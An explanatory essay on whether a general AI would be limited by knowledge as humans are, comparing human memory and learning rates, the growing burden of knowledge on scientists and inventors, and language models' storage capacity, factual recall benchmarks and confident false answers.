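# Would a general AI be limited by its knowledge as humans are, and at what scale would it gain an advantage?

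## What does it mean to be limited by knowledge?

A general AI is a machine that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. No one has time to learn more than a small part of what humanity knows, so people specialise, but a general AI might not have to. A physician who has spent twenty years on kidney disease may never have read a chemistry paper. If a chemist has published the reaction that explains why a drug keeps building up in one patient's blood, the physician will find it only by luck or through a well-read colleague. A machine that has read both literatures has, in some sense, already encountered the reaction and the case reports. It might not connect them, though, and reading about kidneys might not make it good at treating patients.

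Knowledge limits a mind at a task if the mind would do better by knowing more, even with no improvement in its reasoning. Suppose a physician who cannot diagnose a patient is given a relevant chemistry paper. If the physician can then make the diagnosis, knowledge was the limit. If the physician reads the paper carefully and still cannot, the problem lies elsewhere, perhaps in reasoning or in a further fact that the paper does not contain. An observer can find it hard to distinguish these cases.

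### Knowledge and intelligence

Intelligence, as opposed to knowledge, is how well a mind uses what it has. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, adopts a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He also describes a broader notion, optimization power, which includes a mind's allies and resources. Knowledge fits a little awkwardly into this scheme because it is part of the mind, like intelligence, but people can give it to each other, more like money. Two equally intelligent minds can therefore differ greatly in what they achieve.

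*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends judging a mind's generality by how much it learns rather than how much it knows. Its example is two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be quicker on her three routes, but Beth can drive anywhere and can work out a way round the rush-hour traffic. Both have acquired knowledge, but Beth can reuse hers for new trips, which is a reason to distrust any simple count of facts.

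Definitions of general AI differ in how much knowledge they require. In *A Definition of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require a system to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, but explicitly not the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. They score systems on ten equally weighted abilities, taken from a standard psychological theory of human cognition. Three of these are general knowledge, storing new memories, and retrieving old ones. When they scored OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it got nine points out of ten for general knowledge and none for storing new memories. GPT-5 is an old model by now, but its scores illustrate that a system can know a lot without being able to learn on the job. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this definition with a precise standard of comparison,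 but faults it for leaving open whether a system passes if it performs only when someone prompts it.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the "Levels of AGI" framework of Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues as rating depth (how well a system does particular tasks) separately from breadth (how many sorts of task it can do). That separation is useful for thinking about knowledge, because a well-educated adult is a rather low bar for breadth. Such a person is not usually a kidney specialist, a tax lawyer and a structural engineer all at once. People cover the full range of intellectual work only collectively, so a single system that covered it would be broader than anyone alive. But the definition of general AI includes being able to learn, so a general AI need not know every trade at the outset any more than a bright eighteen-year-old does.

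### Knowing that and knowing how

Only some of what the physician knows consists of facts. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished two kinds of knowledge in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), and most later writers start from his distinction. Theoretical knowledge is knowing that something is the case, such as that the kidneys filter the blood. Practical knowledge is knowing how to do something, and people show it by doing the thing well.

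Ryle's main example is chess. A clever player teaches a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly. Even calling the right maxim to mind at the right moment would not be enough, because he would also have to recognise that it was the right one and see how it applied to the position on the board. If that ability consisted in knowing more maxims, he would have to select and apply those too, and so on without end. Ryle concludes that nobody can build up knowing how by accumulating pieces of knowing that. He does allow that written rules, which he calls "banisters for toddlers", help people who are still learning.

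In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle grants that a surgeon who knew little medical science could not be a good one. But he says that excellence at surgery is different from knowing the science, and that the surgeon must also have learned a great deal by practice.

Not all philosophers accept this. Intellectualists hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates the dispute with swimming. An instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells you that this is a way you could swim too. You believe it, but you may still drown if someone throws you in the pool. Many intellectualists answer that you know the right fact but do not yet grasp it in a practical way, and their critics reply that grasping it "in a practical way" already assumes the skill. The dispute may not matter much for comparing minds, because on either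 view someone could repeat every true sentence about swimming and still not know how to swim.

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that has been recorded, such as in textbooks, papers, patents, court judgments or computer code. Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that people have but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularized the idea, pointed out that we can pick a familiar face out of a thousand but usually cannot say how we do it. A nurse who senses that a patient is about to get worse may also be unable to explain how.

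Local knowledge consists of facts about a particular time, place, person or organisation, which usually only those present know. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) called it knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" and contrasted it with scientific knowledge, which is knowledge of general rules. His examples include a shipper who earns a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers and an estate agent who knows which opportunities are open this week. Unlike tacit knowledge, local knowledge is often easy to state. An example is "The spare dialysis machine is on the third floor", which nobody records because it may be false by the evening.

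### Four ways to run short

A mind can be limited because it holds too little knowledge. A physician may not know a fact that chemists know, even though it is in a library. A machine can also lack facts, either because it has no room for them or because they were not in the text it learned from. Tacit and local knowledge is mostly missing for the second reason, since the people who have it have not written it down.

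A mind may also be limited because it learns too slowly. People take many years to become specialists, and the economist Benjamin Jones gave the name "burden of knowledge" to the growing amount a person must learn before adding anything new. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the "well-educated adult" standard for AI on the ground that human cognition is not really general, and proposes that the central measure should be how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This measure is useful even to someone who doesn't accept that objection, because a mind that could learn any field in an afternoon would hardly be worse off for not already knowing it.

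A mind can also hold knowledge that it cannot use. Ryle distinguished "museum-possession" of knowledge, which is merely having it, from "workshop-possession", which is being able to work with it. Someone may have memorized a table of road distances, including the distance from Oxford to Henley, but be unable to work out how far the village of Nettlebed is from Oxford when told how far it is from Henley. Language models have a related failing, which researchers call hallucination, in which they produce a false statement as if it were a remembered fact. Hendrycks and colleagues test for it with a trick question about the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign. Napoleon never campaigned there, but a model could hold all the facts needed to say so and still describe the strategy.

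Finally, there are some things nobody knows. If no one has found out how a new drug behaves in patients with failing kidneys, the answer won't be written down anywhere. Someone may be able to work it out by combining facts already on record. Otherwise, someone has to study the drug in those patients.

### How a language model holds what it knows

Developers build most current candidates for general AI around a language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The model is a network of simple arithmetic operations. It stores whatever it learns in its parameters, the adjustable numbers in that network, which start out more or less random. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and a second program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters very slightly to make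 that token more probable. The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01 and about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5.

Over trillions of tokens, a model has to learn more than grammar to lower its average penalty. Some pharmacology, for example, helps it predict the word after "the body clears this drug mainly through the". Training therefore stores facts in the parameters, though generally not as sentences in one place. Developers then refine the model for particular kinds of work, a stage known as post-training. The heise online article *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes capability improvements as coming increasingly from this stage.

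The training cutoff is the date at which a model's training text ends. Using the model does not ordinarily change its parameters, so it has no information about a paper published the following month unless someone supplies the paper in its context window. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time, including the question, any accompanying documents and the model's own answer so far. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as the machine's working memory. They object to using a very long context window as a substitute for lasting memory because it takes a lot of computation and, in their view, fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

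In retrieval, a program searches a database or the web for relevant passages and copies them into the context window. If the search finds the right text, the model can answer from it instead of from its parameters. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as a search or a piece of code, and another program runs it and adds the result to the context window. This repeats until the model finishes or someone stops it. An agent can also save notes to a file and reread them later, which partly overcomes the limits of the context window.

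A trained model is in effect a large file of numbers, called parameters, and its owner can run many copies of it at once. All copies share the same parameters, but each has its own context window, so information that one copy reads is not available to the others unless somebody passes it on.

### Against whom, and at what scale

Whether a general AI would have an advantage depends on whom it is compared with. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed a scale for this comparison. A "t-AGI" beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* to do them, so a one-hour AGI is compared with experts who have an hour. AISafety.info's *What is the t-AGI framework?* describes an extension to groups, the (t,n)-AGI, which has to beat *n* experts working together for time *t*. Ngo places superintelligence at the far end of the scale, at roughly one year and eight billion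 people.

The three points that matter most along that range are a single expert, such as the kidney specialist; an organisation, such as a hospital, a drug company or a ministry; and humanity as a whole with all its tools, including its computers and whatever other AI systems people control. An organisation pools the knowledge of many specialists and keeps records that outlast them. Sotala reports the view that organisations are intelligent agents more powerful than any individual human. On that view, an AI that outdoes each individual employee has not yet outdone the firm. The term "decisive advantage" makes sense only in comparison with humanity as a whole, because it means a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all opposition.

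Ngo's two numbers describe only the people in the contest. The AI's scale of operation describes the other side, and it has four dimensions: breadth, or how many fields the system covers; speed, or how fast it runs; the number of copies running; and duration, or how long they keep at a task. Speed and duration are easy to confuse. By Sotala's arithmetic, a mind that thinks ten per cent faster than its rival gains more than an extra month of thinking over a year, but it can't use that extra time on a task if it loses track of the task after a day.

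## How much can one person know, and how do people get round the limit?

How much one expert can know depends partly on memory, which several researchers have tried to measure in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten bits are enough to pick one item out of 1,024, because each answer halves the number of candidates.

### What a lifetime holds

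In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, published an estimate of human memory based on what people actually remembered. Most earlier estimates had started from the brain's hardware, counting synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and assuming that each could hold a few bits. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes Landauer's method. He reanalysed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. The experimenters tested them minutes or days later, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would count. Often a second group, who had never come across the material, took the same test to show how many answers an intelligent person could guess. Landauer converted the difference between the groups' scores into bits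 and divided it by the time people had spent studying.

The answer was close to two bits a second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes. As a check, seventy years of sixteen-hour days contain about 1.5 billion seconds, which at two bits each makes 3 billion bits. Nobody studies in every waking second, though, and the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. Mollica and Piantadosi note in *Humans store ∼ 1.5 megabytes during language acquisition* that Landauer's other methods, including one based on how many dictionary words Stanford students knew, all gave the same order of magnitude.

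Merkle points out that Landauer's estimate leaves out the learning of physical skills, such as riding a bicycle. Hunter also criticized the estimate in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Landauer explained how he meant the number in the title of his reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

The number of bits is also a poor measure of how useful knowledge is. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is that knowing English takes about 12.5 million bits, roughly one per cent of Landauer's total. Nearly all of those bits encode the meanings of words. Syntax takes only about 700, but losing them would impair a speaker more than forgetting a few thousand nouns.

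*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people can act on information at about 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains this rate as the amount of uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second. For example, a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, with five characters a word, makes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. The typist slows down sharply when the text is a string of random letters, which is some evidence that the fingers don't set the limit.

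Tasks with little movement give similar rates. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out to 12 bits a second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister also list some activities with higher rates, including reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, so "about 10" is best read as an order of magnitude.

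They use the figure to estimate the most anyone could learn. A person who absorbed 10 bits every second for a hundred years would take in about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Their upper bound for what the brain's synapses could store is about 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much. They think that bound is far too generous, but even a small fraction of it would hold everything a person could learn in a lifetime. Storage may limit what a language model can know, but people seem to be limited by time long before they fill their storage.

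The figure of 10 bits a second leaves out much of what bodies do. Zheng and Meister treat small differences in how hard a typist strikes a key as noise, because these don't change the text. They also leave out activities such as dancing, for which it is hard to define a correct result. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises their view as being that movement carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei does accept the results on conscious tasks, which he calls "airtight" in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

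Zheng and Meister reply to a related objection, that people learn a great deal from what they see without noticing it. They discuss experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. The kittens had learned that edges lie within a range of about 40 degrees rather than anywhere in 180, which amounts to log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This is a reasonable answer about the statistics of natural scenes, but it does not obviously extend to a surgeon's manual skill. Neither estimate helps much in measuring tacit knowledge.

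### A shrinking share

Reading gives a more familiar sense of scale. Someone who reads two books a week from the age of 8 to the age of 78 will finish 7,280 of them, according to *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019). The most extreme case the paper found was the British prime minister William Gladstone, who claimed to have read 22,000, or about six a week for seventy years.

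The supply of papers is much larger than one person can read, and it is growing. Jones (2010), in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, counts 941,000 journal articles published in 2006, which cited 4.37 million different earlier articles. A researcher who read ten thousand papers over a career would have covered about 0.2 per cent of those earlier articles.

Jones shows in a footnote how one person's share of knowledge shrinks as the number of papers grows. If *N* papers exist and a person has time to learn *Q* of them, that person's share is *s* = *Q*/*N*. Taking logarithms gives ln *s* = ln *Q* − ln *N*, so if *Q* stays fixed while *N* grows at some rate, *s* shrinks at that same rate. If *N* grows by 4 per cent a year, the share halves in ln 2/0.04, or about 17 years, and falls to a fifth of what it was over a forty-year career. In Jones's data, publications grew by 5.5 per cent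 a year, which halves the share in about 13 years.

This arithmetic is right, but it counts every paper equally, including those that repeat each other or turn out to be wrong. A kidney specialist also has no use for most of the 4.37 million. Scientists may publish more because their employers reward it, in which case *N* grows faster than knowledge does. To tell whether the growth burdens people, we have to look at how they work.

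### What happened to inventors

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, looked in US patent records for signs that inventors have more to learn before they can add anything. If they do, they can study for longer or master a narrower field. Those who choose a narrower field will need colleagues who know the rest.

He used 2.1 million patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The patent office does not record inventors' ages, so he looked up their names and postcodes on a public website of birthdays and found a unique match for about 56,000 of them. These inventors were not a random sample, but he found that adjusting for how they differed from the others changed his results little.

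All three trends went the way the idea predicts. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade. Jones measured specialisation by how often people who invented alone switched between 414 technological classes from one patent to the next. They switched less over time, which he interprets as a 6 per cent rise in specialisation each decade. He left teams out of this measure because a team can enter a new field by recruiting someone who already knows it.

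Jones also compared fields. Patents cite earlier patents, which cite others in turn, and he used the size of this tree of citations as a rough measure of how much knowledge an invention built on. Patents with bigger trees had bigger teams, and their solo inventors were less likely to change field. But age at first invention hardly varied. In 31 of 36 categories, it was about 29. These included both furniture and organic chemistry, although one would expect organic chemists to have more to learn.

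Jones explains this with a model in which people choose both their field and their education. Nobody would enter a field that demanded many more years of study unless it also paid better, and if it did, newcomers would enter until the advantage disappeared. Education therefore ends up about the same in every field, and people cope with deep fields by learning a narrower slice. If *D* is the depth of a field and *b* the fraction of it that one person covers, the cost of education is (*bD*)^ε, where ε is a positive constant. With the cost fixed, doubling *D* halves *b*. A project that needs the whole field takes 1/*b* people, rounded up, so if it once took two people who each knew half the field, it takes four after the depth doubles.

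The delay also appears among Nobel laureates. The average age at which they did their prize-winning work rose by almost six years over the twentieth century, as Jones reports in the 2010 paper. About half of that rise is because the scientific population got older, and the rest reflects a steep fall in major work by people in their twenties and early thirties. The laureates' age at doctorate rose by about four years over the same period. When the world wars interrupted young scientists' training, they had to make up the lost years afterwards, and their great achievements came later too. This suggests that the delay comes at least partly from the training itself, and not only from a change in academic fashion.

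Even fully trained experts tend to have less impact when they move away from their field. In 2025 a team led by Jones and Dashun Wang, also of Northwestern University, published an analysis of this "pivot penalty". It covered more than 25 million papers in 154 fields, published between 1970 and 2015, and 1.7 million US patents in 127 technology classes, according to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* To measure a pivot in science, the team compared the journals cited in a new paper with those the same researcher had cited before, on a scale from 0 for an identical mix to 1 for no overlap. For patents they compared technology classes instead. Impact, measured by citations, fell steeply as the distance from earlier work grew, and the penalty has become larger since the 1970s.

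Researchers may change direction because their old work was going badly, so the change itself may not cause the penalty. The team therefore also looked at people whom outside events had drawn into new areas, such as the many who turned to COVID-19 in 2020, and found a penalty there as well. It is harder to say how much of the penalty comes from missing knowledge. A newcomer also has no reputation in the field and few friends to cite the paper, which would be handicaps even for someone who had read everything.

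In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* links a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation to about 25 per cent more citations per paper, though the reward shrinks over a career. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* finds that scientists switch topics more often than before. It also finds that the most productive scientists switch less than their peers for roughly the first twelve years of a career, and more after that. These results may be compatible with the pivot penalty, since a scientist can change topic several times without leaving the field. An established scientist also has more to bring to a new topic, and often has students to do some of the learning.

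### Does a better theory lighten the load?

New theories often make old knowledge unnecessary, so the amount a person has to learn may not always grow. An astronomer before Copernicus had to master Ptolemy's system, in which the planets moved on circles upon circles, along with centuries of adjustments that kept its predictions accurate. Nobody needs to learn those adjustments to work on orbits now. Tools also reduce what a person needs to know. A programmer can build something new on a laptop without knowing how to make a processor, and biologists use electron microscopes that they could not design.

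Jones accepts a version of this. He writes that a future scientific revolution could simplify what people have to learn, and his 2010 paper describes a case where this seems to have happened. Quantum mechanics replaced much of the older physics between 1900 and 1927. During those years, physicists did their great work and earned their doctorates at younger ages, while both ages kept rising in other fields. The physicists' ages reached their lowest point in the late 1920s, just as the new theory became established, and then began to rise again.

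Compressing facts into theories does reduce how much people have to learn, but in physics the relief lasted only a few decades. There was soon a large body of quantum mechanics to learn, and students still had to learn Newton's laws because those remain good approximations for most purposes. Some fields are also harder to compress than physics. No theory yet replaces the list of drugs that damage the kidneys in the way that a good theory of gravity can replace a table of planetary positions.

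Another version of the objection is that the trends are real but institutions caused them. Perhaps scientists start later and stay narrower because the people who award grants favour older applicants with safe, specialised projects. That could well explain part of what happened in universities, but it fits the patent data less well, since Jones found team sizes and ages rising under every type of patent owner, including companies and governments. It is still uncertain how much of the trend the burden of knowledge explains, but the share is probably not small.

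### Using what other people know

Writing was the first major way round the limit on what one person can know, because it lets people use a fact without having learned it in advance. It works best for readers who already know roughly what they are looking for and can understand it when they find it. A physician can look up the dose of an unfamiliar drug in a minute, but learning organic chemistry from a book takes far longer.

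Teams can bring in understanding as well as facts. Jones's example is the microprocessor, which began as Ted Hoff's idea. Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture but did not really know how to turn it into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, Federico Faggin, who joined them, was probably the only person in the world who did. The patent data show the same thing on a larger scale. Inventors working alone became less likely to move between fields from 1975 to 1993, but inventors in teams moved as often as before.

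Team papers are also cited more. Science and engineering papers from 1995 to 2005 received an average of 12 citations if they had several authors and 4.6 if they had one. The team papers were over four times as likely to pass a hundred citations. For patents, the gap in average citations was only 18 per cent. Some of the difference must have other causes, such as larger budgets and more authors to publicise the work. But in several fields, people working alone had the advantage in the 1950s and have since lost it, as one would expect if a single person now knows too little.

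Firms keep groups of specialists together after a project ends so that people learn who knows what. A hospital can treat a patient with failing kidneys even though no single employee understands everything involved, from the dialysis machine and blood chemistry to the drug interactions and insurance claim. Each employee needs to know one part and how to hand the work over to the next person.

People trading in a market need even less shared understanding. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has gone. The price rises, and that is all users around the world need to know to economise on tin; they don't need to know why it is scarce. Markets work less well for ideas than for tin, because an idea usually costs much more to create than to copy. Patents partly remedy this, but somebody has to judge whether the idea is new.

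That judgement has become harder for the same reason invention has. Jones notes that the US patent office traditionally gave each application to a single examiner, and that the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, used panels that each covered a narrow area. A broad proposal from a team of five specialists may then go to people who can assess only a fifth of it. Credit is also a problem, because the Nobel Prize still rewards individuals, and researchers who expect to argue over recognition have a reason to work alone even when they would do better together.

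People who pool their knowledge also have to spend time talking. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five people have 10 possible conversations to keep up and twenty people have 190. Organisations cut the number by appointing managers and dividing up the work, but every handover loses some information. Speech is also slow. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites a finding that speech carries information at a similar rate across 17 languages, about 39 bits a second, because speakers of faster languages pack less into each syllable. At that rate, an hour of uninterrupted talk conveys about 140,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. A colleague with twenty years of experience can pass on only a small part of it in a meeting, and has to guess which part the others need.

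## How much can an AI system know, and where does its knowledge run out?

A language model's knowledge may be limited by how much it can store, whereas a person's is limited by the time they have to learn. Developers can train a model on trillions of words in a few months, but everything it retains has to fit into a fixed number of parameters. Researchers measure this storage capacity in bits of information per parameter.

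### Counting the bits

Nobody knows how many bits of knowledge an encyclopedia contains, because its facts overlap and one often helps predict another. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. Their program created as many as 20 million people, gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and city of work, and wrote short English biographies from these details. Since it picked the values at random, the information in them is easy to calculate. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so a birth date carries log₂(67,200), or about 16 bits, while one of 300 universities carries about 8. The city of work adds none, because it follows from the employer. Each person comes to about 48 bits, excluding the name.

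They trained models on nothing but these biographies and used how well each model predicted the details to calculate the minimum it must have stored. This was about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model sizes and shapes. At that rate, 100 million parameters hold the details of roughly four million people. To reach it, training had to include each fact about 1,000 times, usually in varied wording. With 100 repetitions, the rate fell to 1 bit per parameter.

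Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models, with up to 20 million parameters, on meaningless strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, because 2^11 is 2,048, and no pattern helps a model predict it. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, only one bit of uncertainty remains, so the model must be supplying the other ten. The researchers added up these bits over all the data. The total rose as they added more strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They consider this a lower bound, since training doesn't necessarily find the best possible use of the parameters.

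A model with a trillion parameters, at 2 to 3.6 bits each, would hold 2 to 3.6 trillion bits, or 250 to 450 gigabytes. Landauer estimated that a person remembers roughly a billion bits from a lifetime, so the model would hold 2,000 to 3,600 times as much. It would also hold about 70 to 120 times the most that anyone could absorb in a century at 10 bits a second.

These ratios are rougher than they look. Landauer's figure is for what people had actually retained, whereas the machine figures are capacities under ideal training. The brain may well have the larger capacity, since the generous upper bound for its synapses was 50 terabytes. The two machine figures also measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model can use, for example to answer a question about a person's birthday, and their models also had to learn some English. Morris and colleagues counted anything that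 made an exact string easier to predict. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) applied the same method to small models learning random answers to sums and got only 0.785 bits per parameter.

Ordinary training text is also much messier than the text in either experiment. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell twentyfold, even though each fact appeared 100 times in training. When they put a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address such as wikipedia.org might appear before an article, capacity fell only twofold. The model learned to prioritize the marked text without being told it was useful.

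Even so, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Large models have at least a hundred times as many parameters, so they probably hold far more explicit knowledge than any person, though nobody can say exactly how much more.

### Testing what models have retained

In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could say that a Chinese university runs an annual hacking contest called Hackergame, but it made up the names of the challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list nineteen real ones. Bojie Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, had been asking new models about the contest for years. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), first published in April and since revised, turns the idea into a test of 1,400 factual questions.

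The questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. Li sorted them with six models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into tier 3, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six answered correctly. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. Whatever difficulty Li asked for, about 82 per cent of its questions landed in the two easiest tiers, presumably because a model cannot write questions about facts it hasn't learned. Li therefore took most of the hard questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists. A typical hard question names a little-cited researcher and asks for the person's subfield and one paper or colleague.

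Li gave the test to 93 open models, whose sizes are public and run from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + a constant

Each tenfold increase in size therefore added about 16 percentage points, and each doubling about 5. Size alone accounted for 91 per cent of the variation between models. On the hardest tier, the best models of any kind scored 22 to 28 per cent, and Li suspects some of those answers were lucky guesses.

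He then looked at whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Reasoning improved much faster, with models of a fixed size gaining about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The first version of the paper also attracted attention because Li used the line in reverse to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two researchers reran his code. They found that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because different researchers shared a name, and that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, although the paper said it did not. Correcting both problems cut the estimates for the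 top closed models from around 10 trillion parameters to around 1.5 trillion.

Li replied that his own AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review. He also said that giving a single size estimate would not be honest. His revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 faulty questions and gives wide ranges, such as 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. So the size estimates deserve little weight. But the finding relevant here, that models of a given size had not learned more facts over time, held up in every check the two researchers tried.

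### Why skill shrinks and facts do not

A model that learns the rule for long multiplication can use it to multiply any two numbers, so it no longer needs the examples it learned from. But it has to store the year in which a particular town opened its museum, because no rule gives that year. If the year could equally be any of about 500, it carries about nine bits of information, and a model cannot, even in theory, store many such years in fewer bits each on average. At 2 bits per parameter, each year takes up four or five parameters.

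Li writes that a model's parameters store facts, carry out procedures such as reasoning, and handle language. Better training methods can reduce the number of parameters needed for procedures and language. Researchers have reported that models' ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, a trend they call the Densing Law. But no training method can reduce the number of bits in an arbitrary date. A small model can therefore match an older, much larger one at reasoning while storing far fewer facts.

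Running out of storage capacity may help a model learn general rules. When Morris and colleagues switched from random strings to real text, their models first memorised individual passages. The models got better at predicting unfamiliar text only once there was more training text than they could memorise. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, which is that a model at capacity has to share information between examples to save space. If so, a model with unlimited storage might learn fewer general rules from the same text.

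Current models may be able to store more facts despite Li's flat trend. Developers may have had little reason to teach them more about obscure bridges, and one commenter on the replication doubted that training on the very long tail of knowledge would ever be worthwhile. Models of a fixed size might gain some facts if developers filtered out more junk or repeated rare documents more often.

### The long tail

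A few facts appear throughout the written record, but an enormous number appear only once or twice. These rare facts are called the long tail, and they probably include most of what specialists know about their subjects.

Fame is an imperfect guide to what models know about a thing. Li measured the prominence of institutions and places by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover them. For the most prominent, models got the name right 73 per cent of the time but the founding year only 47 per cent. For the most obscure, the figures were 30 and 26 per cent. A famous bridge may appear in thousands of documents, but few of them give the year it opened. Models do unusually well on the founding years of journals and unusually badly on those of towns. Li's explanation is that citations constantly print a journal's name alongside dates, while a town's founding year usually appears in one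 paragraph of one article.

Models are also more likely to recognise well-known people. On average, 59 per cent of the models tested recognised a computer scientist with at least 10,000 citations, but only 7 per cent recognised one with fewer than 100. Creating widely used software seemed to help more than extra citations did, since tutorials and blog posts repeat the names of such tools, but this finding comes from a close look at only 20 researchers.

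A model that has "read everything" may not have retained it all. If a chemical reaction appears in only one paper, a model may have processed that paper in training and kept nothing it could later retrieve. Reasoning for longer does not recover the fact. When Li let models think before answering, their scores rose by about 2 points on average, with no gain on the hardest tier.

### Private files and recent events

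A lot of explicit knowledge never reaches the training text. Hospitals keep patient records confidential, companies do not publish their manufacturing procedures, and researchers leave failed experiments unpublished. Making a model larger would not give it this information. The owners can give a model access, but a general AI would not have that access just because it was intelligent, and two rival drug companies are unlikely to open their files to the same system.

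A model's training also leaves out anything published after its cutoff. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Even at the 2006 rate of 941,000 journal articles a year, researchers would publish about 470,000 more in the six months after that. Models also seem to know less about things that were recent at the cutoff, because people had not yet written much about them. In Li's data, the models did best on institutions and places dating from 1900 to 1950, where 40 per cent of their answers were correct, compared with 26 per cent for those founded since 2000.

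### Confident false answers

A gap does less harm if the model admits to it. One reason models often guess instead is that most tests count only correct answers, so a guess can gain a mark and never lose one. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set out to measure knowledge and invention together. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and engineering. The models get no tools, and the instructions tell them that it is better not to answer than to answer wrongly. The score is

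100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

so a model that answers nothing gets zero. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering gains it *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average. It should therefore answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

In November 2025 the best score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-5 answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly, the joint highest, but it answered 81 per cent of the rest wrongly. A year later, on the harder second version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 per cent correctly and had a net score of 67. It must have answered about 12 per cent wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right.

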